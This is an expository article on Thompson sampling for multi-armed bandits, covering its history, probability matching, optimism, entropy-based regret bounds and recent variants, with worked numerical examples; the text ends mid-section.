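# Optimism and entropy regularisation in Thompson sampling, and when exploration helps exploitation

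## Bandit problems and three ways to choose an arm

Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose pay-offs are uncertain. Before each choice, the agent draws one plausible set of pay-offs at random from its beliefs and takes the option that is best under that set. William R. Thompson published the idea in 1933 for medical trials, where a doctor wants to learn which of two treatments works better without giving half the patients the worse one. Researchers mostly ignored it for the next eight decades. Interest returned after several strong test results, among them those in Chapelle and Li (2011). *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* tested the rule on simulated problems, advert selection and news recommendation at Yahoo.

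The rule addresses the multi-armed bandit problem. "One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine, which has one lever and takes players' money. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2020) traces the technical use to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice, and then in people choosing between the two levers, or arms, of a machine.

### The bandit problem

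Suppose a player has pulled each of two levers five times. The left one paid 10 dollars twice and nothing three times, so it averages 4 dollars. The right one paid 10 dollars once and nothing four times, so it averages 2 dollars. Ten pulls remain. The player can exploit by pulling the lever that looks best now, or explore by spending a few pulls on the right lever in case its low average was bad luck. Each exploratory pull probably costs the player money, which the player recovers only if the right lever turns out to be better and enough pulls are left to profit from it.

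Formally, a stochastic bandit has $k$ arms, and arm $a$ has a fixed reward distribution whose mean $\theta_a$ the agent does not know. In each round $t = 1, \dots, n$, the agent chooses an arm $A_t$ and receives a random reward $X_t$ from that arm's distribution. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. Its choice does not affect which arms are available in later rounds or their reward distributions, whereas in reinforcement learning more generally, an action can change the agent's later situation.

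A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown means $(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k)$. After each reward it applies Bayes' rule to get its posterior, the distribution over the means given everything it has observed. We write $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ for the posterior mean and standard deviation of $\theta_a$. The standard deviation $\sigma_a$ measures the agent's uncertainty about the arm's mean reward, and it shrinks as the agent pulls the arm. The spread of individual rewards around that mean is a separate quantity, which more data does not reduce.

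Regret is the usual measure of how well the agent does. If $\theta^*$ is the mean of the truly best arm, the regret over $n$ rounds is

$$R_n = n\theta^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^n X_t\right],$$

the reward an agent would expect from pulling the best arm every time, minus the reward this agent expects to collect. The same number equals a sum over arms: the gap $\theta^* - \theta_a$ multiplied by the expected number of times the agent pulls arm $a$. So an agent may pull a slightly inferior arm fairly often at little cost, but it has to drop a terrible one quickly.

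Regret depends on the true means, which the agent doesn't know. Bayesian regret removes this dependence by averaging $R_n$ over the prior. In principle, the ideal policy is the one with the smallest Bayesian regret, but finding it takes too much computation except in small problems. Lattimore and Szepesvári estimate that an exact solution for five arms, rewards of 0 or 1 and 50 rounds involves about $10^{11}$ distinct belief states. Researchers therefore study rules that an agent can compute quickly.

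### The greedy rule, UCB and Thompson sampling

Three such rules matter here, and all of them fit the same loop.

1. Give every arm a score.
2. Pull the arm with the highest score, breaking ties arbitrarily.
3. Observe the reward, update the posterior, and go back to step 1.

Only the score differs.

| Rule | Score of arm $a$ |
|---|---|
| Greedy | the posterior mean, $\mu_a$ |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | $\mu_a + c\,\sigma_a$, with a confidence multiplier $c \ge 0$ |
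| Thompson sampling | $\tilde\theta_a$, from a single random draw of all the means from the posterior |

The greedy rule is pure exploitation, since it maximises immediate expected reward and places no value on learning. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its weakness with three arms that pay 1 with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with a uniform prior, so it expects 0.5 from an arm it has never tried. If it starts with the worst arm and wins twice, it will keep pulling that arm and neglect the two better ones, because further pulls bring its estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5.

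UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, so an arm can score highly because the agent expects a high reward from it or because the agent knows little about it. Each pull of an arm shrinks its bonus. Some versions use no prior and replace $\sigma_a$ with a margin of error that depends on the number of pulls. Chapelle and Li note that the variants all use a confidence level that rises over time, which keeps the agent from permanently abandoning an arm after a bad start. For their advertising test, they used a mean-plus-standard-deviation score with a fixed multiplier, as in the table.

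The code for Thompson sampling is almost the same as for the greedy rule, but it uses a random draw in place of the posterior mean and has no bonus or multiplier. The draw is a plausible value for the arm's *mean*, not for a single reward, so an agent that has pulled a very noisy arm ten thousand times will draw nearly the same value every round. In Chapelle and Li's advertising test, which combined real adverts and page visits with simulated clicks, standard Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.81%, against 4.14% for the best UCB setting they tried.

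### Matching the probability of being best

Thompson sampling has an exact property that the later arguments depend on. The probability that the agent chooses arm $a$ equals the posterior probability that arm $a$ is the best one:

$$P(A_t = a \mid \text{history}) = P\big(\theta_a = \max_b \theta_b \mid \text{history}\big).$$

Given the history, the true means $\theta$ follow the posterior as far as the agent can tell, and so does the vector $\tilde\theta$ that the agent draws. The best arm is the one with the largest entry in $\theta$, and the chosen arm is the one with the largest entry in $\tilde\theta$. Since the two vectors have the same distribution, the best arm and the chosen arm do too.

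The probability on the right is an integral over every possible set of means, which is intractable for complicated models. The agent doesn't need to compute it, because drawing one set of means from the posterior and choosing the best arm in that set already selects each arm with the right probability. Lattimore and Szepesvári use this matching property as the key step in proving that, for bounded means and well-behaved noise, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt{kn\log n}$, so regret per round falls towards zero.

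Russo and colleagues give an example in which an agent has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with 2 successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Arms 2 and 3 have similar posterior means, but the agent is almost certain that arm 2 is worse than arm 1, and it can't yet rule out arm 3. A common alternative, acting greedily most of the time and otherwise picking an arm at random, would explore arms 2 and 3 equally often and waste the pulls on arm 2.

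Thompson started from the probabilities rather than from the draw. In *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), which restates his rule from two years earlier, he lets $P$ be the probability that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2. If treatment 1 is used a fraction $f(P)$ of the time, the risk of using it when it is the worse one is $(1-P)f(P)$, and the corresponding risk for treatment 2 is $P f(1-P)$. Thompson wanted the two risks to be equal, which $f(P) = P$ achieves. Each is then $P(1-P)$, and the total risk of using the wrong treatment is $2P(1-P)$.

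Calculating $P$ by hand was laborious, so Thompson built a machine out of a cardboard box and some ball bearings. Say treatment 1 has failed $r$ times in $m$ trials and treatment 2 has failed $r'$ times in $m'$ trials. He put $m+1$ white balls and $m'+1$ black ones in the box, shook them into a line and read from the left. If he came to white ball number $r+1$ before black ball number $r'+1$, the next trial went to treatment 1. The shuffle is equivalent to the random draw in the modern algorithm because, with a uniform prior, the position of white ball number $r+1$ among randomly scattered balls follows the posterior distribution of treatment 1's failure rate. In one set of runs, he made treatment 1 fail every time and treatment 2 fail half the time. In four separate runs of 40 trials, the box sent 5, 9, 7 and 5 trials to treatment 1.

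### One uncertain arm and one known arm

The smallest problem on which the three rules behave differently has two arms. The agent's belief about the mean reward of the uncertain arm, U, is $N(0, 1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent is sure that the mean reward of the known arm, K, is 0.5.

The probability that U is the better arm is $1 - \Phi(0.5) = 0.309$, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.5. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

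An agent using the greedy rule compares 0 with 0.5 and pulls K. Pulling K teaches it nothing, so its beliefs never change and it pulls K in every round. Averaged over the prior, the regret from always pulling K is 0.198 per round. Under UCB the score of U is $0 + c \times 1 = c$ and the score of K is $0.5 + c \times 0 = 0.5$, so the agent pulls U if the multiplier $c$ exceeds 0.5. Under Thompson sampling the draw for K is always 0.5, so the agent pulls U when the draw for U exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability 0.309.

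In the first round, Thompson sampling picks the wrong arm more often than the greedy rule does. The greedy choice is wrong whenever U is better, which has probability 0.309, while Thompson sampling is wrong with probability 0.427, by Thompson's formula $2P(1-P)$. Thompson sampling would therefore be the worse choice in a single-round game, and any advantage it has must come from how the agent uses the information in later rounds.

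To see what one pull of U teaches, suppose that single rewards scatter around U's mean with variance 1, and that the agent pulls U and receives a reward of 2. For normal beliefs and normal noise, Bayes' rule comes down to arithmetic with precisions, where precision is one divided by variance. The prior has precision 1 and the reward has precision 1, so the posterior has precision 2 and variance 0.5. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the reward, weighted by their precisions:

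$$\mu_U = \frac{1 \times 0 + 1 \times 2}{1 + 1} = 1.$$

The agent's belief about U is now $N(1, 0.5)$, with a standard deviation of 0.707. The probability that U is best is $\Phi\big((1 - 0.5)/0.707\big) = \Phi(0.707) = 0.760$. If the reward had been −1, the belief would have been $N(-0.5, 0.5)$ and the probability 0.079.

| Belief about U | Thompson sampling pulls U with probability | Greedy rule pulls | UCB pulls U when |
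|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 1)$, before any pull | 0.309 | K | $c > 0.5$ |
| $N(1, 0.5)$, after a reward of 2 | 0.760 | U | always |
| $N(-0.5, 0.5)$, after a reward of −1 | 0.079 | K | $c > 1.41$ |

The last row shows why the multiplier in UCB usually grows. With $c$ fixed at 1, an agent that got −1 from its first pull of U would go back to K and never try U again, just like a greedy agent. A Thompson sampling agent would still try U about once every thirteen rounds until it learned more.

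A single pull of U can also lead an agent that cares only about expected reward to prefer U. Any first reward above 1 raises U's posterior mean above 0.5. Before the pull, the agent's predictive distribution for that reward is $N(0, 2)$, whose variance is the sum of the variances of its belief and the noise, so the chance of a reward above 1 is 24%. The greedy agent would switch to U after such a reward, but because it chooses by current expected reward, it never pulls U to see one.

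This small example raises two questions. The first is what makes Thompson sampling explore. UCB explores because of the term $c\,\sigma_a$, but Thompson sampling draws once and takes the best arm, with no explicit exploration term. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) write in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* that how posterior sampling balances exploration and exploitation "remains a mystery". When the agent pulls U 30.9% of the time, it might be overvaluing an arm because its reward is uncertain, or spreading its choices because it can't tell which arm is best. The second question is whether exploration can benefit an agent that only exploits, one that puts no value on learning and for which K is currently better than U by 0.5.

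## How Thompson sampling is optimistic about uncertain rewards

Thompson sampling is optimistic because it pulls the arm with the highest draw. It has no bonus like UCB's, and for fixed beliefs its draws for arm $a$ average to the posterior mean $\mu_a$. But an uncertain arm is mostly pulled when its draw is high, so the draws that lead to a pull are above $\mu_a$ on average.

### What an arm is worth when it is best

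Write $A^*$ for the truly best arm, and ignore ties. Whatever the true means are, exactly one arm is best, so the maximum mean is a sum with only one non-zero term:

$$\max_a \theta_a = \sum_a \mathbf{1}\{A^* = a\}\,\theta_a,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{A^* = a\}$ is 1 if arm $a$ is best and 0 otherwise. Now take the posterior expectation of both sides. The expectation of a quantity that is zero unless some event happens equals the probability of the event times the quantity's average when it does happen. Therefore

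$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \theta_a\big] = \sum_a P(A^* = a)\;\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid A^* = a].$$

This is exact for any posterior, including one in which the arms' means are correlated. By the matching property, Thompson sampling chooses arm $a$ with probability $P(A^* = a)$, and the average value it draws for arm $a$ when it chooses that arm is $\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid A^* = a]$.

In the running example, U beats the known 0.5 with probability 0.309. Its average value in those cases is $\phi(0.5)/(1 - \Phi(0.5)) = 0.352/0.309 = 1.141$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. K is worth 0.5 in every case. The expected maximum is

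$$0.309 \times 1.141 + 0.691 \times 0.5 = 0.698.$$

When a Thompson sampling agent pulls U in the first round, the value it sampled for U averages 1.141, although it expects a reward of 0 from that arm.

The overvaluation has a price. The draw carries no information about the true means beyond what the history already gave, so a pulled arm still pays $\mu_a$ on average. The expected regret of one round is therefore

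$$\sum_a P(A^* = a)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid A^* = a] - \mu_a\big),$$

which is the average amount by which the agent overvalues the arm it picks. In the example that is $0.309 \times 1.141 = 0.352$. The greedy rule loses only 0.198 in the first round, and UCB with a multiplier above 0.5 loses 0.698, because it pulls U for certain.

The excess over the posterior mean changes as the agent learns:

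| Belief about U | Probability that U is best | Mean of U if U is best | Excess over posterior mean | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 1)$ | 0.309 | 1.141 | 1.141 | 1.141 |
| $N(1, 0.5)$, after a reward of 2 | 0.760 | 1.289 | 0.289 | 0.409 |
| $N(-0.5, 0.5)$, after a reward of −1 | 0.079 | 0.819 | 1.319 | 1.866 |

The last column is the closest thing Thompson sampling has to UCB's multiplier $c$. It isn't fixed. It is small when U is the favourite and large when U is a long shot, because a long shot needs a very lucky draw to win. (An upper bound on this excess, in terms of the arm's probability of being best, is what later turns it into a UCB-style bonus.)

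### Optimistic on average, not in every round

A UCB score is never below the posterior mean, but a single posterior draw often is. The draw for U falls below 0 half the time. This does no visible harm in the example, because Thompson sampling then chooses K, whose score is exactly 0.5.

If a second uncertain arm whose mean also has the belief $N(0,1)$ replaces K, the higher of the two draws averages 0.564, so the agent is optimistic on average. But in a quarter of rounds both draws are negative, and the agent pulls an arm that it has just undervalued. This looser property is called stochastic optimism. It means that the highest draw is too favourable on average, but not necessarily in any given round.

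The expected maximum is never below the highest posterior mean, because in every possible case the maximum is at least as large as any one arm's mean. The two are equal only if the agent is certain which arm is best, which is also when the entropy of the best arm's identity is zero.

Thompson sampling is not optimistic about the value of the best arm. Given the history, the highest sampled mean and the true highest mean have the same distribution, so the sampled value is right on average. If the posterior is continuous, the sampled value is also equally likely to be too high or too low. The agent's mistake is to attribute that value to the arm it picked, which may not be the best one.

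### The link to confidence bounds

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Posterior Sampling*, used the matching property to carry proofs about UCB over to Thompson sampling. Start with UCB. Let $U_t(a)$ be the upper confidence bound for arm $a$ in round $t$, and let $\bar A_t$ be the arm with the highest bound. Subtract and add bounds in the regret of the round:

$$\theta_{A^*} - \theta_{\bar A_t} \;\le\; \big[\theta_{A^*} - U_t(A^*)\big] + \big[U_t(\bar A_t) - \theta_{\bar A_t}\big].$$

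The inequality holds because UCB picked the arm with the highest bound, so $U_t(A^*) \le U_t(\bar A_t)$. If the bounds are valid, the first bracket is almost always negative. The second is the gap between the bound and the true value for the arm the agent pulled, and it shrinks as the agent pulls that arm again. The usual explanation for why optimism works is that a UCB agent either chooses well or learns something about the arm it overestimated.

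A Thompson sampling agent doesn't maximise $U_t$, so that step is unavailable. The matching property gives something better. Given the history, $U_t$ is a fixed function, and the chosen arm $A_t$ has the same distribution as $A^*$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t) \mid \text{history}] = \mathbb{E}[U_t(A^*) \mid \text{history}].$$

The two expectations cancel, and the same split holds as an equality. Summed over $n$ rounds,

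$$\text{Bayesian regret} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[U_t(A_t) - \theta_{A_t}\big] + \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\theta_{A^*} - U_t(A^*)\big].$$

This argument does not require $U_t$ to be a bound. In the first round of the running example, with a score of $c$ for U and 0.5 for K, the first term is $0.309\,c$ and the second is $0.309\,(1.141 - c)$. Their sum is 0.352 for any $c$, which matches the regret found above.

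The result is useful because we are free to choose $U_t$. A UCB agent acts on particular bounds, so it performs worse if they are loose. In Thompson sampling, the bounds appear only in the proof, so we can choose the tightest ones available. Finding better bounds therefore improves the guarantee without changing the algorithm.

For $k$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy put an interval of half-width $\sqrt{(2 + 6\log n)/N}$ around the average reward of an arm pulled $N$ times. The chance that an arm's true mean ever leaves its interval is at most $1/n$, so such failures cost at most $k$ in total. The interval widths make up the rest. The $j$-th pull of an arm contributes an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{j}$, and these add up to something like $\sqrt{N}$ per arm. For $n > k$ the total is

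$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le 2k + 4\sqrt{kn\,(2 + 6\log n)}.$$

This bound grows at the same $\sqrt{kn\log n}$ rate as the earlier one but has explicit constants. With ten arms and a million rounds, it guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.12 per round. The bound is loose, but it holds for any prior, including priors that make the arms' rewards depend on each other.

The equality relies on the agent's prior being correct. Russo and Van Roy show that if it is wrong, the Bayesian regret under the true prior is at most the regret the agent would have if its own prior were true, multiplied by the largest ratio of the true prior density to the agent's. That ratio can be huge or infinite, for instance if the agent gave zero probability to something that turned out to be true.

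Thompson sampling can also be easier to compute than UCB. When the actions form a polytope and rewards are linear, maximising a UCB score is NP-hard in general, whereas Thompson sampling only solves a linear programme for the sampled parameters.

This does not show whether optimism is why Thompson sampling does well, because the proof relies on a comparison with optimistic scores that the agent never computes. A more direct test is to vary the amount of optimism and measure the effect on regret.

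### Removing the low draws

*Optimistic Bayesian Sampling in Contextual-Bandit Problems* (May, Korda and colleagues, 2012) treats a Thompson sampling score as the posterior mean plus a random exploratory value. That value averages zero and is often negative, which makes little sense as a reward for gathering information. It also usually makes the arm with the highest posterior mean less likely to be chosen as that arm's uncertainty grows. Optimistic Bayesian Sampling removes the negative values by scoring each arm with the draw or the posterior mean, whichever is higher.

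In the first round of the running example this changes nothing, because U still needs a draw above 0.5. But after a reward of 2, U's posterior mean is 1, so its score can't fall below 1 and the agent always pulls U. Ordinary Thompson sampling would still pull K 24% of the time.

May and colleagues found that the optimistic version beat ordinary Thompson sampling in every test. In four simulated problems with rewards of 0 or 1, over 5,000 rounds, its advantage was larger with four arms than with two, though it also seemed to have somewhat more very bad runs. It did clearly better in a simulation where each arm's reward depended linearly on an observed variable. On Yahoo news recommendation, using logged clicks on four articles, the improvement was small.

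Chapelle and Li tried the same change with ten arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.48, and called the gain "marginal". They suggested that with many arms, the winning draw is probably above its arm's posterior mean anyway. For example, if the arms all have the same symmetric posterior and the draws are independent, the winning draw is below the mean only when every draw is, which happens in a quarter of rounds with two arms and about one in a thousand with ten.

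This doesn't fit very well with the widening gap between two arms and four. But regret of every kind is larger with more arms, and the two experiments differ in length, with Chapelle and Li's running for up to ten million rounds. Removing low draws probably helps a bit, mostly early on, when one uncertain arm is already ahead.

Chapelle and Li also reduced exploration by narrowing the posterior before sampling from it. This often lowered regret over moderate horizons, but a few runs had very high regret, and the long-run average regret was higher. So exploring more than Thompson sampling already does isn't automatically an improvement.

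### Adding more optimism

Tong Zhang's Feel-Good Thompson Sampling (2022) changes the posterior itself. Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, write the rule as sampling the parameters $\theta$ of a reward model $f_\theta$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{s<t}\big[\eta\,(f_\theta(x_s) - r_s)^2 - \lambda \min(b, f_\theta(x_s))\big]\Big).$$

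Here $p$ is the prior, $x_s$ and $r_s$ are the features and reward from round $s$, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the data get. The squared term penalises parameters that fit past rewards badly. The last term favours parameters that predict high rewards, up to a cap $b$. With $\lambda = 0$ the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling.

Feel-Good Thompson Sampling is motivated by a worst-case result for linear bandits. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of $d$ numbers, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For the worst possible weights, Thompson sampling's regret over $n$ rounds is guaranteed to be at most of order $d\sqrt{dn}$, and on some problems its regret is that large. Feel-Good Thompson Sampling achieves regret of order $d\sqrt{n}$, the best possible.

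Anand and Liaw asked how this holds up when the agent can only sample approximately, as is normal with large models. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which approximate a draw by taking a long random walk through the parameter space. Here is the total regret on a simulated linear problem with 20 parameters and 10,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs:

| Size of the bonus, $\lambda$ | Langevin sampler | Langevin sampler with a correction step |
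|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Thompson sampling) | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.01 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 63.7 |
| 0.5 | 235.8 | 212.8 |
| 1.0 | 612.7 | 528.3 |

The only improvement is from 62.6 (with a standard deviation across runs of about 10) to 50.8 (about 16). Large bonuses performed very badly. The paper's abstract reports that the feel-good version generally performs better in linear and logistic bandits, but these numbers support that only for a well-chosen small bonus.

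With neural networks, ordinary Thompson sampling had the lower regret on four of six real data sets, and on a set of handwritten digits its regret was 1,706 against 2,882. Anand and Liaw suspect that the noise from training a network already produces plenty of exploration. These results don't contradict the theorem, which is about exact sampling on the hardest problems, because these problems probably weren't the hardest.

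Extra optimism does have a clear benefit for something other than reward. After a bandit experiment, people often want a confidence interval for each arm's mean. The standard formula can fail, because the rewards influenced how many times the agent pulled each arm. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain the problem with two equally good arms. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the errors in the two sample averages, measured in standard errors. If the agent has pulled both arms equally often, it picks arm 1 next with probability

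$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{0.5}\,W_1 - \sqrt{0.5}\,W_2\big).$$

Suppose two arms are identical, but through ordinary luck arm 1 looks one standard error better than it is and arm 2 one standard error worse. Thompson sampling then pulls arm 1 with probability 0.921. More data doesn't help, because the errors don't shrink relative to the standard errors. Noise in the estimates keeps affecting which arm is pulled, so the split between the arms never settles on a predictable value.

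Yan and Zhong's first remedy is to multiply the variance of the draws by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the experiment. With a factor of 4, the 0.921 falls to 0.760. Their second remedy leaves the variance unchanged and adds a UCB-style bonus to the mean, so the agent favours whichever arm it has pulled less. With either remedy, tied best arms end up with equal shares of the pulls, and the textbook confidence interval becomes valid in long experiments.

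Regret increases by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. In simulations with six arms, three of them tied for best, ordinary Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, but its nominal 95% intervals could cover the true value less than 95% of the time.

### Exploration without guaranteed optimism

Theorists of linear bandits use "optimistic" in a stricter sense than valuing an arm above its posterior mean. A posterior draw is optimistic if the highest value it gives any action is at least the true value of the best action. Earlier worst-case proofs for Thompson sampling required this to happen with some fixed probability in each round. They ensured this by widening the posterior by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d\log n}$, which led to the extra $\sqrt{d}$ in the regret guarantee.

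Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026), in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, force optimism more simply by replacing the random part of each score with its absolute value, so that it can only raise the score. They scale it to match the UCB bonus on average. The proof is nearly as short as the one for UCB and gives the same guarantee as Thompson sampling. In their experiments the new rule was worse than Thompson sampling by a constant factor, and roughly level with it once they removed the scaling. On a shortest-path problem, both rules did far better without the widening, which suggests that the forced optimism was there to make the proof work.

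Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, dropped the requirement altogether. They proved that unmodified Thompson sampling has regret of order $d\sqrt{n}\log n$, within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, if the set of actions is smoothly curved, with no corners or flat faces. Their proof tracks what the agent learns instead of how highly it values the action it chooses.

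When the set of actions is curved, any change in the drawn weights changes the best action. So even a draw that undervalues every action sends the agent to a slightly different action from last time, and the reward there gives information about a new direction. Earlier proofs did not count what the agent learns from such draws.

UCB has the same property. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, studied linear UCB with a bonus too small to guarantee an upper bound on the reward. On curved action sets, the regret per round still falls towards zero for any fixed positive multiplier on the bonus. In a ten-dimensional simulation, using a quarter of the theoretically valid multiplier reduced regret by about 40%, even though the true weights were outside the confidence region in about three quarters of rounds.

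This changes when the set of actions has corners. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give an example with a diamond-shaped set, where an agent with too small a multiplier has nearly a 50% chance of never playing the best action. A small change in the estimated weights leaves the agent at the same corner, where it learns nothing new.

In an ordinary bandit with separate arms, the action set has corners rather than a curved boundary. In the running example, draws of −1 and 0.4 for U both send the agent to K, where it learns nothing. The agent explores only when the draw for U exceeds 0.5, which is well above U's posterior mean. So the curved-set argument can't replace optimism in this case.

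## How uncertainty about the best arm drives exploration

Optimism in Thompson sampling refers to how high the winning draw is. How often the winner is an arm the agent thinks is unlikely to be best depends on how sure the agent is about which arm is best. The agent can be very sure of that while knowing little about the arms' rewards.

Entropy puts a number on this decision uncertainty. Write $p_a$ for the posterior probability that arm $a$ is the best one. Then

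$$H(A^*) = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a,$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the agent is certain which arm is best, and $\log k$ when all $k$ arms are equally likely to be. In the running example it starts at 0.618, close to the two-arm maximum of 0.693. A first reward of 2 from U lowers it to 0.551, and a first reward of −1 lowers it to 0.275. Because Thompson sampling matches probabilities, $H(A^*)$ is also the entropy of the agent's next choice.

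### Unsure of the reward, or unsure of the choice

Suppose the agent's belief about U's mean is $N(10, 4)$ and K still pays 0.5. The standard deviation is 2, so the agent is twice as unsure about U's mean as in the original example. But K is the better arm only if U's mean is at least 4.75 standard deviations below its expected value, which has a probability of about one in a million. Decision uncertainty is practically zero, so a Thompson sampling agent pulls U in essentially every round.

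Now suppose the agent has pulled two arms thousands of times, and its beliefs about their means are $N(0.51, 0.01^2)$ and $N(0.50, 0.01^2)$. It knows both means almost exactly. The difference between them has an expected value of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.014, so the first arm is better with probability 0.760. In the running example, U has the same probability of being better after a reward of 2, and the entropy is also the same, at 0.551. In both cases Thompson sampling gives the less promising arm 24% of the pulls.

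However, one round of Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 0.220 in the running example after that reward and 0.0044 with the two nearly tied arms, fifty times less. Entropy measures uncertainty about which arm is best, but does not measure how much reward would be lost by choosing the wrong one.

### Paying regret for information

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) relates regret to how fast this entropy falls. The information gain of a round is the expected drop in $H(A^*)$ from seeing its reward. In the running example, with noise of variance 1, pulling U reduces the entropy from 0.618 to about 0.443 in expectation, a gain of 0.17. Pulling K gives no information. A Thompson sampling agent pulls U with probability 0.309, so its expected information gain in the first round is 0.054.

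The information ratio compares what a round costs with what it teaches:

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{(\text{expected regret in round } t)^2}{\text{expected information gain in round } t}.$$

For Thompson sampling in the first round, this ratio is $0.352^2 / 0.054$, or about 2.3. The greedy rule has a lower regret of 0.198, but it learns nothing, so its ratio is infinite. A rule whose ratio is always small can have high regret in a round only when that round is likely to reveal a lot about which arm is best.

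A limit on the ratio gives a limit on total regret, because there is only so much to learn. Say the ratio never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$. The expected regret of each round is then at most the square root of $\bar\Gamma$ times that round's information gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of $n$ square roots is at most the square root of $n$ times the sum of the terms inside them. The expected gains are successive reductions of the same entropy, which can't go below zero, so together they are at most the entropy the agent started with. Therefore

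$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, H(A^*)\, n}.$$

Nothing so far is specific to Thompson sampling. Its matching property comes in when Russo and Van Roy prove that its ratio has a limit. The expected regret of a round is

$$\sum_a p_a\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid A^* = a] - \mu_a\big),$$

the average overvaluation from the previous section. The information gain works out as

$$\sum_a \sum_b p_a\, p_b\, D_{ab}.$$

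Here $D_{ab}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's current forecast of arm $a$'s reward and the forecast it would make if it learned that arm $b$ is best. It is zero when the two forecasts are identical and grows as they differ more. In this sum, $p_a$ is the probability that the agent pulls arm $a$, and $p_b$ is the probability that arm $b$ is best. Both come from the same distribution only because Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is best.

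That lets the two sums be compared term by term:

1. The square of a sum of $k$ terms is at most $k$ times the sum of their squares. So the squared regret is at most $k\sum_a p_a^2\,(\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid A^*=a] - \mu_a)^2$.
2. For rewards between 0 and 1, the squared difference between the means of two forecasts is at most half their divergence. So the squared regret is at most $\frac{k}{2}\sum_a p_a^2 D_{aa}$.
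3. The terms $p_a^2 D_{aa}$ are the part of the information gain where $b = a$. The other terms are never negative, so the squared regret is at most $k/2$ times the whole gain.

The ratio is therefore at most $k/2$. The proof also shows why the pulls with the most regret are informative. Thompson sampling overvalues arm $a$ when learning that $a$ is best would greatly raise the agent's forecast of its reward. In that case, observing the arm's rewards also gives a lot of information about whether it is best.

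Combining the two results gives

$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,H(A^*)\,n}.$$

With ten arms, a million rounds and no initial idea of which arm is best, this bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.0034 per round, compared with 0.12 from the confidence-bound proof. If the agent begins 99% sure of one arm and splits the other 1% evenly, the bound falls to 0.0006. As far as Russo and Van Roy knew, no earlier regret bound for any algorithm depended on how unsure the agent was about the best arm. When rewards are linear in $d$ features, $d$ replaces $k$ in the bound, however many arms there are.

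Like entropy, the bound doesn't account for how much reward is at stake. For the two nearly tied arms, it allows a regret of 7.4 over 100 rounds, although an agent that always pulled the worse arm would expect to lose only 1.4.

### A penalty on greed

Qu and colleagues looked for an objective that Thompson sampling optimises in each round. They first circulated their account in 2025 and revised it in 2026, and it appeared at that year's ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *What Does Thompson Sampling Optimize?*

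Take two arms. Let $M = \mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_1, \theta_2)]$ be the expected mean of the best arm, and let $x$ be the reward the agent expects from its next pull, which depends on how it splits its choices. Qu and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's $x$ is the value that minimises

$$(M - x)^2 + \nu x, \qquad \nu = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_1 - \theta_2,\ \mathrm{sign}(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\big).$$

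The first term is the squared expected regret of one round, and on its own it would make the agent greedy. The second term penalises expected reward, so the agent sometimes chooses the arm with the lower posterior mean. The strength of the penalty, $\nu$, is the covariance between the reward gap and the identity of the better arm, coded as +1 or −1. This covariance is zero when the agent is certain which arm is better.

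Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = M - \nu/2$. In the running example $M = 0.698$ and $\nu = 0.704$, so $x = 0.346$. Direct calculation gives the same value, since a Thompson sampling agent pulls K with probability 0.691 and expects 0.5 from K and 0 from U.

The same equation shows that $\nu$ is always twice the expected regret of the round, so any rule can be written in this form by setting the penalty to twice its own regret. For example, a UCB agent that is certain to pull U in the first round has $\nu = 1.396$. Writing Thompson sampling as a penalised optimisation is therefore informative mainly because its penalty is a covariance that depends only on the agent's beliefs.

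The covariance also splits into two factors that are easy to interpret:

$$\nu = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\big) \times \text{average cost of a mistake}.$$

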